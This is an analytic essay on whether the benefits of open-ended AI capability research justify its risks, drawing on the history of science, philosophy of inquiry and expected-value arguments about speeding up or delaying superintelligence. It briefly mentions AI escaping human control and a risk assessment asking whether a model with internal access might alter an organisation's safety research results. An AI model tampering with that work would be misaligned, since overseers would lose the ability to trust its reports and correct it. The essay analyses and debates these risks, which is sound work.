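# Can the Benefits of Open-Ended AI Research Justify Its Risks?

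## What is to be justified, and how the argument runs

Open-ended capability research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable across many tasks, without a fixed application in mind. Its best-known products are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can write, program and answer scientific questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and companies are investing hundreds of billions in the infrastructure to train and run such systems. Defenders of the research expect it to bring new medicines, scientific discoveries and wider prosperity. Critics answer that a system that can provide these benefits can also help with weapons and crime, and that a far more capable one might escape human control.

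Nuclear physicists had a version of this dispute in the first half of the twentieth century, and virologists had another after 2011. Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI comes from those two disputes.

### One task or many

AlphaFold, from Google's AI company DeepMind, was built for a single task, which makes it a useful contrast to open-ended systems. Its researchers knew before they started what it was for and how to tell whether it worked. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem that had been unsolved for more than 50 years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network designed around what biologists know of proteins. The network takes in the protein's sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives, and outputs the positions of the protein's atoms. In a blind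 test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide).

Claude Mythos Preview is a general language model that the company Anthropic developed and began to share with selected partners in 2026. Anthropic tested its ability to find weaknesses in software, using about 7,000 entry points into existing programs. Two earlier Claude models crashed programs but never took control of one, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and describes the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

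Generality comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines a general-purpose model as one trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. By a similar test, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, a successor of the 2021 system, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact or to design new peptides. Those uses are all within molecular biology, however, whereas a language model can write both poetry and malware. The case for and against the research becomes harder to assess as the range of uses widens.

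### Dual use when nobody knows the uses

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both good and harmful ends. The phrase comes from arms control, where it referred to civilian technology with military applications. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026) traces it to 1993 and contrasts that sense with a later one based on benefit and harm. The later sense suits AI better because many feared misuses, such as fraud, are not military. A downstream benefit is a good that arises later, when the research is applied. For example, if chemists use a predicted protein structure to design a drug, the drug is a downstream benefit, but knowledge of the structure is not.

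The standard difficulty is the dual-use problem, which the philosopher Thomas Douglas defines in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). It arises when a project is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether the project is morally permissible. One way to resolve the problem is a "use assessment", which involves working out the likely uses and then deciding partly on that basis.

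Such an assessment has something definite to examine when it covers a single experiment on a single virus, but much less when it covers general ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) points out that a language model's overall error in predicting text falls in a regular way as developers scale it up. A developer can therefore forecast that the next model will be better, but it is much harder to forecast which particular skills will appear. The uncertainty continues after training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that new tools or instructions can change what a finished system can do, and that the same added capability might help detect errors in one setting and support harm in another.

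General research makes it impossible to list every use beforehand and weigh each one, but some uses can still be assessed. Replying to a similar claim about science in general, Douglas argues that we know something about potential misuse when we know of a mechanism for it and of people who want to use that mechanism. A government that sells arms to rebels cannot foresee every use of them either, but few people would excuse it from thinking about the likely ones. Anthropic may not have known in advance how good its model would be at breaking into software, but it was no great surprise that better programming skill would help attackers.

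### The harms at issue

Four harms dominate the debate. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Concentrated power is the danger that a few people who control very capable AI will use it to dominate everyone else. Economic disruption is the loss of jobs and wages if AI takes over a wide range of cognitive work.

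In their extreme forms, some of these risks would amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The evidence for them is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence on cybersecurity, while the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. On biology, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an April 2026 international expert statement warning that frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

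Reducing one of these harms can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from alignment, the usual remedy for loss of control, which means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. Because an aligned system does what its users want even when they want something terrible, preventing loss of control this way can make misuse and concentrated power more likely. They allow that some methods could reduce one danger without increasing the other, but they judge that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Claims that safety research will reduce risk therefore need to specify which risk.

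### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument that the benefits justify the research has five premises:

1. The research yields a good, either knowledge worth having for itself or downstream benefits.
2. The good is large enough to outweigh the harms that the research risks.
3. Nobody could obtain the same good more safely.
4. Those who do the research are entitled to impose its risks on everyone else.
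5. Refraining would not lead to a better outcome, given what others would then do.

Premises 2 and 5 look alike, but premise 2 compares the research with a world without it, while premise 5 compares it with what would happen if one laboratory or country stopped and its rivals carried on.

Most of this has a precedent in American rules for virus research. In 2011 scientists modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals, an example of "gain-of-function" research, which enhances a pathogen to study it. The US government paused funding for some work of this kind in 2014 and ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework of eight principles, which *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) reprints. Among other things, the potential benefits to society must justify the risks, there must be no feasible and equally effective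 way to answer the same question with less risk, and the project must be ethically justifiable. None of the eight concerns what other laboratories would do. In May 2025 an executive order directed the government to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until it had a new or revised policy (*Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, 2025).

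Evans thinks the test of alternatives is far too easy to pass. Scientists who change their method nearly always change their question a little, so hardly any experiment has an alternative that answers "the same question". The result changes if an alternative only has to serve the same purpose. Evans cites an official benefit analysis that found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals on influenza, and 3 of 13 on coronaviruses. Premise 3 is therefore worded in terms of the same good, not the same question. We can learn how to build a general model only by building one, but there may be several ways to get a malaria drug.

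Numbered premises may also make the matter look like a checklist. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, argues that importance, proportion between benefit and risk, and democratic support all come in degrees, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That seems right for premises 2 and 3, since the greater the danger, the greater the good has to be and the harder one should look for a safer route. It is less persuasive for premise 4, because when a surgeon operates on an unwilling patient, excellent odds of success do not make up for the missing consent.

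### Where the four positions part

Those who put the pursuit of knowledge first accept premise 1 in its strongest form, with the knowledge itself as the good. Some also hold that scientists need not settle the other premises. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism, on which scientists may choose what to study without morally appraising its likely uses. Isolationists can accept that the good must be large enough and that somebody must have authority to take the risk, but they leave these matters to governments and engineers.

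Those who would not delay the benefits accept all five premises and rely mostly on the size of the good. The clearest recent example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who is also in danger without the operation. About 170,000 people already die every day, and Bostrom calculates that people now alive could gain life expectancy from the attempt even at a high risk of disaster. However, a patient can agree to surgery, and humanity is not a single patient who can agree to the risk, so premise 4 needs support from elsewhere.

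The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is among those who would weigh the risks first. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) grants that the benefits could be enormous, but notes that nobody has a convincing plan for aligning superintelligent systems, and takes seriously the growing view that it may be necessary to "pull the brakes" on capability progress. This amounts to denying premise 2 as matters stand, and also premise 5, since on this view a slower course would be better. Many who take this view reject premise 4 too. In *Full speed ahead*, which responds to Bostrom's paper among others, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

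People who would favour beneficial applications and restrain harmful ones dispute Premise 3. They agree that AI can do great good, but think much of that good could come from safer work, such as specialised systems, or from protective technology that arrives before the dangerous kind. This policy is usually called differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. It depends on being able to tell the two apart. Mythos Preview is a difficult case for the policy because Anthropic found that the same improvements made the model much better at both repairing and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

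### Three meanings of "justify", and three choices

Some of the disagreement is about what the argument should prove. Calling research justified may mean that it is permitted, so that doing it wrongs nobody, that it is the best available option, or that it is required, so that not doing it would be wrong. Douglas's dual-use problem concerns permission. Evans is concerned with the best option, and complains that the American rules permit experiments even when a different experiment would do more good at less risk. Selgelid's scale runs from research that nobody should conduct to research that may be obligatory.

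If the five premises are true, they make a good case that the research is permitted and that no alternative is better, but they do not show that it is required. That conclusion also depends on somebody owing the benefits to the people who would otherwise go without them, and writers who move from "this would save lives" to "delay is wrong" have often skipped that step.

People also confuse the decisions about whether to do the research at all, how fast to go, and whether to release the result. In 2026, some leaders of AI companies called for pacing, which means continuing development while limiting how fast capabilities advance, so that safety work can keep up. Bostrom separates the three decisions, and under many assumptions he recommends moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone could accept his advice about release and reject his advice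 about speed.

Anthropic made different decisions about researching Mythos Preview, releasing it and using it internally. It did the research, but limited outside access to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release would need safeguards against misuse that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. Meanwhile, its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic's risk assessment of the model considers whether an AI system with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's work, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company did not believe that this model had dangerous goals of its own. Withholding a model from the public limits misuse by outsiders, but does little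 about dangers that arise inside the company.

### Expected value, and whose lives count

To say that a good is "large enough" one needs some way to set uncertain gains against uncertain losses. The usual tool is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a laboratory could run a project with a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people. In lives, the expected value is

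0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 900 − 500 = 400.

Taken alone, the project looks worth running. But if the laboratory could instead run a safer project, with a 60% chance of saving 800 lives and no chance of killing anyone, that would be the better choice. Its expected value is 480, even though it can never save as many people. The estimate of the danger matters just as much. If the chance of an accident in the risky project is 20%, its expected value drops to −200, and it breaks even at one chance in six. Nobody can measure the corresponding probabilities for advanced AI nearly that precisely. The calculation also does not take into account whether the people at risk agreed to bear it, which is why premise 4 has to be separate.

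Counting lives also requires deciding whose lives to count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose that waiting 20 years would cut the risk of extinction from superintelligence from 10% to 5%. On a person-affecting view, the delay would do serious harm, because a great many people now alive would die before the benefits arrived. On an impersonal view, it also matters that the delay would make all later generations five percentage points more likely to exist, and they could vastly outnumber the people alive today.

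Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view. A 2003 paper of his showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can in theory be the best choice if they lower existential risk. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to hurry. In a preface to the online version of the 2026 paper, Bostrom stresses that the paper leaves out important factors that an all-things-considered judgement about the best timeline would have to include.

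Few people hold either view in pure form. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, distinguish the aim that life eventually reach its full potential from the aim that this happen soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of it, and note that the weight of each depends on one's values. Giving weight to future people also doesn't always make preventing extinction the priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can shape the long-term future in other ways. If that is right, a world that survives the arrival of superintelligence could still turn out much better or much worse for later generations, depending, for example, on how many people share in the power superintelligence brings.

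## The case from knowledge: research is worth doing before anyone knows its use

The first of the five premises is that the research yields a good. For those who put knowledge first, knowledge is that good, whether or not anyone has a use for it. The classic statement of this view is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) by Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Flexner recalls asking the industrialist George Eastman to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner answered that Marconi's share was negligible, because James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888, neither with any thought of their use.

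Knowledge has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it makes possible. Flexner claims both for science. Vannevar Bush, who ran much of American military research in the Second World War, relied mainly on instrumental value when he urged the US government in 1945 to pay for basic science. He argued that new products and treatments grow out of research that has no practical end in view. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that science advances best when scientists choose their own problems. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and some fit AI research much better than others.

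### Knowledge as an end

Flexner wanted to abolish the word "use." He held that a poem, a symphony, a mathematical truth or a new scientific fact is justification enough for a university. He hoped the scholars at his institute would turn out to be useful, but he refused to defend the institute on that ground. Polanyi thought taxpayers could share this attitude. New findings in astronomy had excited the British public much as they excited astronomers, so he believed universities could honestly ask voters to pay for exploring the nature of things.

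Most people would agree that knowing how the Earth formed has some value, but it is harder to say how much compared with other things. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of a 2001 book, the philosopher Philip Kitcher rejects the view of the "scientific faithful", who believe that the value of knowledge typically overrides practical concerns. He argues that scientists look for significant truths rather than just any truths, and that what counts as significant depends on human interests, including the practical projects of earlier generations. Talent and money are also limited, so research that harms nobody can still be unjustified because of the good that the researchers could have done elsewhere.

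Open-ended AI research does produce some knowledge of this kind. Two striking findings about learning are that a program trained to predict text can also translate and write code, and that its errors shrink in a regular pattern as developers scale it up. But most of the money goes into building working systems, and developers often cannot explain how those systems produce their results. A language model, like a newly bred organism, has to be studied before anyone understands it. Models may also produce new results, as with the mathematical proofs of 2026, though whether such results add to human knowledge is a separate question.

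The intrinsic value of knowledge also gives little reason to hurry. Whatever is true about learning systems today will still be true in twenty years, and people can understand it just as fully then. Those who die in the meantime miss the discovery, but that is a smaller loss than missing a cure. Someone who cares only about knowledge could accept a long delay if it made humanity more likely to survive and keep learning.

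### Uses that nobody foresaw

The instrumental argument starts from the observation that many useful discoveries came from people who were not looking for a use. As a student in Strasbourg, Paul Ehrlich neglected his dissections to play with coloured dyes at his microscope, and hospitals all over the world later used his staining methods to examine blood. Mathematicians trying to understand gambling laid the foundations of insurance. If nobody could have predicted that these projects would be useful, a funder who pays only for expected uses will turn down some of the most valuable research. Flexner's remedy is to leave able people alone and accept that much of their work will lead nowhere.

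Polanyi's example is the theory of relativity. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel programme what technical uses the theory might have, and neither could think of any. Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier and had begun work on it ten years before that. Within months of the broadcast, the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy through a loss of mass according to Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². By that equation, one gram of lost mass yields about 9 × 10¹³ joules, as much as some 21,000 tons of TNT. No planner in 1905 could have supported Einstein for the sake of the bomb, because a dozen or more major discoveries were still needed to make it possible.

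The mathematician G. H. Hardy, a visitor to the Princeton institute, made a similar mistake in print. In 1940 he wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for relativity or number theory, and that it was unlikely anyone would for many years. He was proved wrong about relativity by 1945 and about number theory in the 1970s, when cryptographers based a code on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Codes of that type have since protected bank payments and military messages.

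A critic can take the relativity example further, however. By January 1945 many people in the secret American bomb project knew what Polanyi and Russell could not guess. Einstein, one of Flexner's first appointments, could not have foreseen the weapon in 1905. But in August 1939, after chemists had split uranium, he sent President Roosevelt a letter about an atomic bomb, as Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director of the institute, recounts. Uses are hard to foresee when many discoveries still lie between the research and the application, and they get easier to foresee as fewer remain. Frontier AI is much closer to where physics was in 1939 than in 1905, since its developers usually start selling access to a new model soon after training it.

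The examples are also weak evidence because nearly all of them are successes. Showing that undirected research produces more benefit than directed research would require counting the failures of both, and neither Flexner nor Polanyi does this. Flexner's own essay includes research done for a practical purpose. Pasteur studied beer-brewing and the condition of French vines, and Frederick Banting found insulin for use in diabetes. Flexner replies that such people drew on knowledge that others had gathered with no use in mind. That is plausible, but it implies that the two kinds of research complement each other and leaves open how much of each to fund. Useful results can also take a long time to arrive. Kitcher observed in 2001 that biologists had known the molecular details of sickle-cell anaemia for half a century without gaining a successful treatment from them. Regulators first approved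 a gene-editing therapy for the disease in 2023.

### Unforeseen harms

Flexner wrote as war was breaking out in Europe, and he knew that science had made war worse. Chemists studying carbon compounds found that nitric acid acts on substances such as benzene and glycerine. The discovery led to the dye industry and to nitroglycerine, from which Alfred Nobel made dynamite. Both railway builders and armies used dynamite. Flexner blamed the destruction on "the folly of man" and thought scientists were no more at fault for it than for an earthquake.

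He may be right about the blame, since a chemist who could not have known about mustard gas did nothing wrong by studying sulphur compounds. But a society deciding how much open-ended research to support has to count harms like mustard gas as well as benefits like dyes. If nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, some of its harms will be unforeseeable too. Flexner's own institute, according to Dijkgraaf, unintentionally enabled both the nuclear and the digital revolutions.

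The case for unselective support works best when the worst result of a project is wasted money, which is how Flexner describes the cost. Suppose a funder backs 1,000 projects at a cost of 1 unit each. Nobody can tell them apart beforehand, but five of them will each bring benefits worth 500 units. The programme gains

5 × 500 − 1,000 = 1,500 units,

even though 995 projects produced nothing. A failure never costs more than 1 unit, while a success can be worth almost any amount. Now suppose that one of the 1,000 projects leads to a harm of 2,000 units. The total drops to −500. These figures are invented, but they bring out a condition that the argument needs: large harms have to be rarer or smaller than large benefits. Somebody has to show that for the research in question, and the unpredictability of research cannot do it for them.

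An essay on the website Human Progress defends AI while accepting that nobody can predict all the consequences, harmful or beneficial, of knowledge they don't yet have. There will therefore always be some chance that a discovery leads to mass destruction, but the essay argues that ignorance is dangerous too. Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have mostly been white, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The physicist David Deutsch objects that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge also protects people, for instance against asteroids.

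Deutsch gives a good reason to think that knowledge in general does more good than harm, but not that the next discovery will. Some discoveries protect people from harm that others make possible, so the order in which they arrive matters. The asteroid impact that the essay describes happened 66 million years ago, and dangers on that timescale are a reason to keep learning but give little reason to refuse a ten-year delay. Nearer dangers, such as pandemics, make a better case for speed, but a defender of open-ended research who cites them is appealing to a benefit that people can already name.

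### Who chooses the problems

Polanyi explains his argument with a jigsaw puzzle. If several helpers have to finish a giant puzzle as fast as possible, and each works alone on a share of the pieces, hardly any of the pieces will fit together. If they all work in sight of one another, then whenever one helper fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible, and nobody needs to give orders. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's published results. Polanyi concludes that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." An authority that tried to direct scientists would have only its own knowledge to go on, and progress would almost stop.

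Polanyi's main evidence is a 1945 attempt to improve the balance of British science. The committee that funded the universities asked the Royal Society to draw up lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. After a year the Society sent out a few recommendations, which had almost no effect. The failure of one half-hearted plan is weak evidence for so general a rule, though his puzzle example is a reasonable argument by itself.

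Polanyi explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. This matters for AI because companies do most of the frontier work. His mechanism depends on scientists choosing their own problems and publishing what they find. Researchers at a frontier company work largely on what the company needs, and the company has commercial reasons to keep its training methods secret, so teams at different companies can't see much of each other's work.

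A defender of the companies could point out that Polanyi regarded the market as another system in which independent people adjust to one another, using prices instead of published results. On this view, firms that compete to build better models are organising themselves too. But prices reflect what buyers and sellers care about, so they can leave out harm to others, such as a hospital whose computers a criminal attacks using a model. Polanyi also distrusted the influence of business on science. Where scientific opinion is weak, he wrote, politics and business "play havoc" with appointments and research grants. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, would moderate Polanyi's main conclusions but takes his warnings about economic influence seriously.

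Kitcher points out that industrial laboratories also employ pure researchers, so working for profit does not by itself disqualify anyone. His test is whether a researcher's lack of interest in applications can be justified. He thinks it probably can be for superstring theorists, because any practical results are too remote to specify, but it cannot be for people who ought to see how others will apply their work. A university group that studies why neural networks learn at all will often pass this test, but a company that raises billions by promising applications will not.

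### Freedom to think and freedom to act

Some defenders of research appeal to a right to inquire, whatever the results. The scientific faithful, as Kitcher describes them, accept limits on how scientists work and condemn the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, but they object when moral or political judgements decide which questions scientists may ask. Their position draws on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which defends the expression of unpopular views because the accepted opinion may be wrong, a mistaken one may contain part of the truth, and even true beliefs harden into prejudice if nobody challenges them. Joshi goes further in *The Censor's Burden*, arguing that even knowledge about the claim in question is not enough to justify censoring it.

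All this protects opinions and the evidence for them. A limit on training very large models would still let people hold and publish opinions about AI, but it would stop them from building those models and perhaps from learning what they could by building them.

The philosopher Hans Jonas based a general argument on this difference in 1976. De Oliveira and de Souza (2021) explain in *A ciência pode tudo?* that Jonas thought science had once been a "moral island". Knowing a truth hurts nobody and leaves no less of it for others, so people who only contemplated the world could claim complete freedom. Modern science is no longer such an island, because scientists find things out by experiment, and an experiment is an act. They also depend on technology for their instruments, on outsiders for their money, and on practical applications for many of the problems they study.

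Jonas's most troubling case was recombinant DNA, the then-new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had to make a new organism to learn what it would do, because no simulation could take its place. The organism could then reproduce and might escape, so researchers could discover only afterwards that they should not have done the experiment. Scientists took this danger seriously and declared a moratorium until they could agree on guidelines.

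Training a frontier model is similar in one important way, since developers can learn what the model can do only by testing it after it exists. But a model on its developer's own computers does not multiply like a bacterium, and the developer can switch it off. The comparison is closest when a developer lets a model act on live systems, or publishes it for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies.

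Jonas's argument shows that research is subject to ethical judgment, but not what that judgment should be. Even a pupil who drops a ball in a physics lesson is intervening in the world. *Political philosophy of experimentation* draws a suitably modest conclusion from the same starting point, that thinking of science as intervention raises questions of power and control alongside questions of truth. It seems reasonable to decide how free an experiment should be by how far its effects can reach. Theorists would then keep most of the old immunity, while a laboratory building the most capable system yet would have the weakest claim to it.

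During the controversy over recombinant DNA, the biologist David Baltimore defended scientific freedom in *Limiting science* (1978). He argued that scientists must be free to determine the direction of basic research, but conceded that society must determine its pace. By that standard, society can set the pace of AI development without violating free inquiry. Telling researchers to work on protein structures instead of general models would be harder to reconcile with it.

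### When inquiry harms others

Kitcher used Mill's ideas to argue against unrestricted inquiry, first in a 1997 article and then in his book. He thought Mill cared most about the freedom to pursue one's own good in one's own way. On this reading, free discussion matters largely because it serves that freedom, so research that leaves some people less able to live as they choose can undermine its own justification.

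Kitcher considers research into whether members of some race or sex are naturally less suited to prestigious roles. He supposes that the evidence is likely to be indecisive, so that a careful reader would give the claim a probability of about 0.5. A society that retains some old prejudice would treat the same evidence as almost conclusive and withdraw help from people who are already worse off. Because the research could harm these people, and would hardly improve their lives even if the evidence favoured equality, Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it. He still opposes a ban, because people would take it as a sign that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth.

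His critics would rather improve the research than abandon it. In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi (2012) reports an objection from Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, who fear that if conscientious scientists withdraw, they will leave the field to people with worse motives. Eigi's own solution follows the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a community produces knowledge only if it responds to criticism from many points of view. On this view, other scientists can refuse to accept biased claims as knowledge without anyone having to stop the research.

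This solution does not apply well to AI. In Kitcher's example the damage comes from what people believe, so criticism can repair it and a ban can make it worse. Criticism does not stop a program that breaks into computers from working, so Kitcher's objection to bans does little to defend AI companies. The worry about leaving the field to others does apply to AI, and it falls under premise 5, on what rivals would do.

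AI research also falls under Kitcher's underlying principle that a right to inquire gives way when the inquiry predictably harms others, especially people who are already badly off. He would give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt, so a lot depends on how predictable the harm is. In his most extreme example, a scientist looks for a way of cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish that would set off an explosion far worse than Hiroshima. Even committed defenders of free inquiry may accept that nobody should look for that recipe. A general AI model differs in having many good uses, but the principle still applies to some of its harms. Developers cannot plead ignorance about attacks on software after tests like Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, whereas Einstein could have pleaded ignorance about the bomb in 1905. Loss of control is more speculative, so there is real doubt about it, which Kitcher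 would resolve in favour of inquiry.

### Asking researchers to look ahead

Computer scientists have also argued about a much milder demand than a ban. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its possible harms. One objection to such requirements is that early-stage research may be years away from any product, so asking researchers to predict its applications restricts their independence. The Canadian education specialist Stephen Downes quotes this objection and agrees with it, mostly because he says AI researchers are not experts in ethics. He argues that the companies and institutions that fund them should handle ethical questions through research ethics boards.

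The objection is weak as a point about freedom, since asking researchers to think about consequences does not forbid any experiment. It is stronger as a point about accuracy. Polanyi and Russell failed to predict the consequences of a theory that was already forty years old, so someone who has found a slightly faster way to train small networks may be able to do little more than guess.

Downes's division of labour resembles what Douglas calls Restricted Isolationism, a weaker form of scientific isolationism. It excuses individual scientists and research groups from judging the likely uses of their work, but not governments or the scientific community as a whole. Douglas finds this more plausible than exempting everybody. For it to work, though, some institution must be independent of the research and understand it well enough to judge it. A frontier AI company chooses, funds and profits from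 its own research, and its staff usually know the most about what a new model can do. Even if they cannot predict how society will use the model, they can report what it did in their tests.

### One good among others

In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator with which physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson. Kitcher recalls that physicists had spoken eloquently about the ultimate constituents of matter, but the politicians judged other demands more urgent. They could make that judgment and still accept that the knowledge was worth having. Physicists found the particle in 2012 with a different machine, so the cancellation only delayed the discovery.

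Open-ended AI research can be defended in the same way, by the knowledge it produces and by the chance of uses that nobody has thought of yet. Neither reason has a fixed weight, and both must be set against the dangers of the research as well as its expense. Most defenders of frontier AI also name specific uses they want it for, usually starting with medicine.

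## The case from benefits: delay costs lives

Defenders of AI research who name specific benefits can argue against delay in a way that defenders of pure knowledge cannot. If AI will one day cure diseases that kill people now, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

The best-known list of hoped-for benefits is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and running as millions of copies, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of its arrival. He hopes they will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His dream scenario for poor countries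 is economic growth of 20% a year, which would double an economy in less than four years.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries have driven most progress in biology, and that talented people could have made many of them much sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. Large numbers of capable AI systems might shorten such gaps. Sickle-cell anaemia is a less encouraging example because patients waited a long time for a treatment, although Amodei could reply that better researchers would have found the gene-editing tool earlier.

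Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about the dangers, including misuse, loss of control, concentrated power and lost jobs. Häggström reads Amodei as still insisting that advancing capabilities is the only way to go. The essay ends, "We have no time to lose."

This hope predates today's AI companies. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every scientific field and asked whether people should speed up or slow down its development.

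### From a discovery to a treatment

None of the cures on Amodei's list had arrived by late 2026, and no large developing economy was growing even half as fast as he hoped. This doesn't refute him, because his ten-year period starts only once the country of geniuses exists, and he gave late 2026 as about the earliest date for that. But the benefits that could save the most lives are still forecasts, while some of the dangers, such as attacks on software, can already be measured.

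Discovering a drug faster may not bring a cure much sooner, because the drug must still be tested in people. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on that target. The company has said that it went from starting the project to having a candidate drug in only about 18 months. Testing the drug in people then took years. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

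A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Researchers first look for dangerous side effects in a few dozen people, then for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred, and finally compare the drug with existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The trials often take around a decade, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. Manufacturers must then make a successful drug in quantity, and health systems must pay for it.

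Better AI could pick better candidates and so reduce the failures, but some of the waiting comes from the disease itself. Suppose researchers give an anti-ageing drug to half of a group of 10,000 people, in which 1% would normally die each year. If the drug cuts deaths by a fifth, they will need to observe about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the effect, which takes around seven years. If it halves the death rate, about 65 deaths are enough, and the trial could finish within a year. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.)

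This arithmetic supports the view in Amodei's essay that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work. He notes that regulators cleared the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within nine months. Very effective drugs would move through trials faster, but it would still take ten years to find a side effect that appears after ten years, and people would want to know about it before taking an anti-ageing drug for life. Patients also couldn't start a treatment as soon as an AI system designed it, however brilliant the system.

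Bostrom also doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world. He bases his case for speed on what superintelligence itself could do.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some critics do, because people can stay safe by declining to play roulette, but nobody is safe now. By his figure, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century. The heart patient in his analogy can expect to live several more months without an operation. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery concentrates the danger in a single day and offers many healthy years if it succeeds.

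His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

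(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

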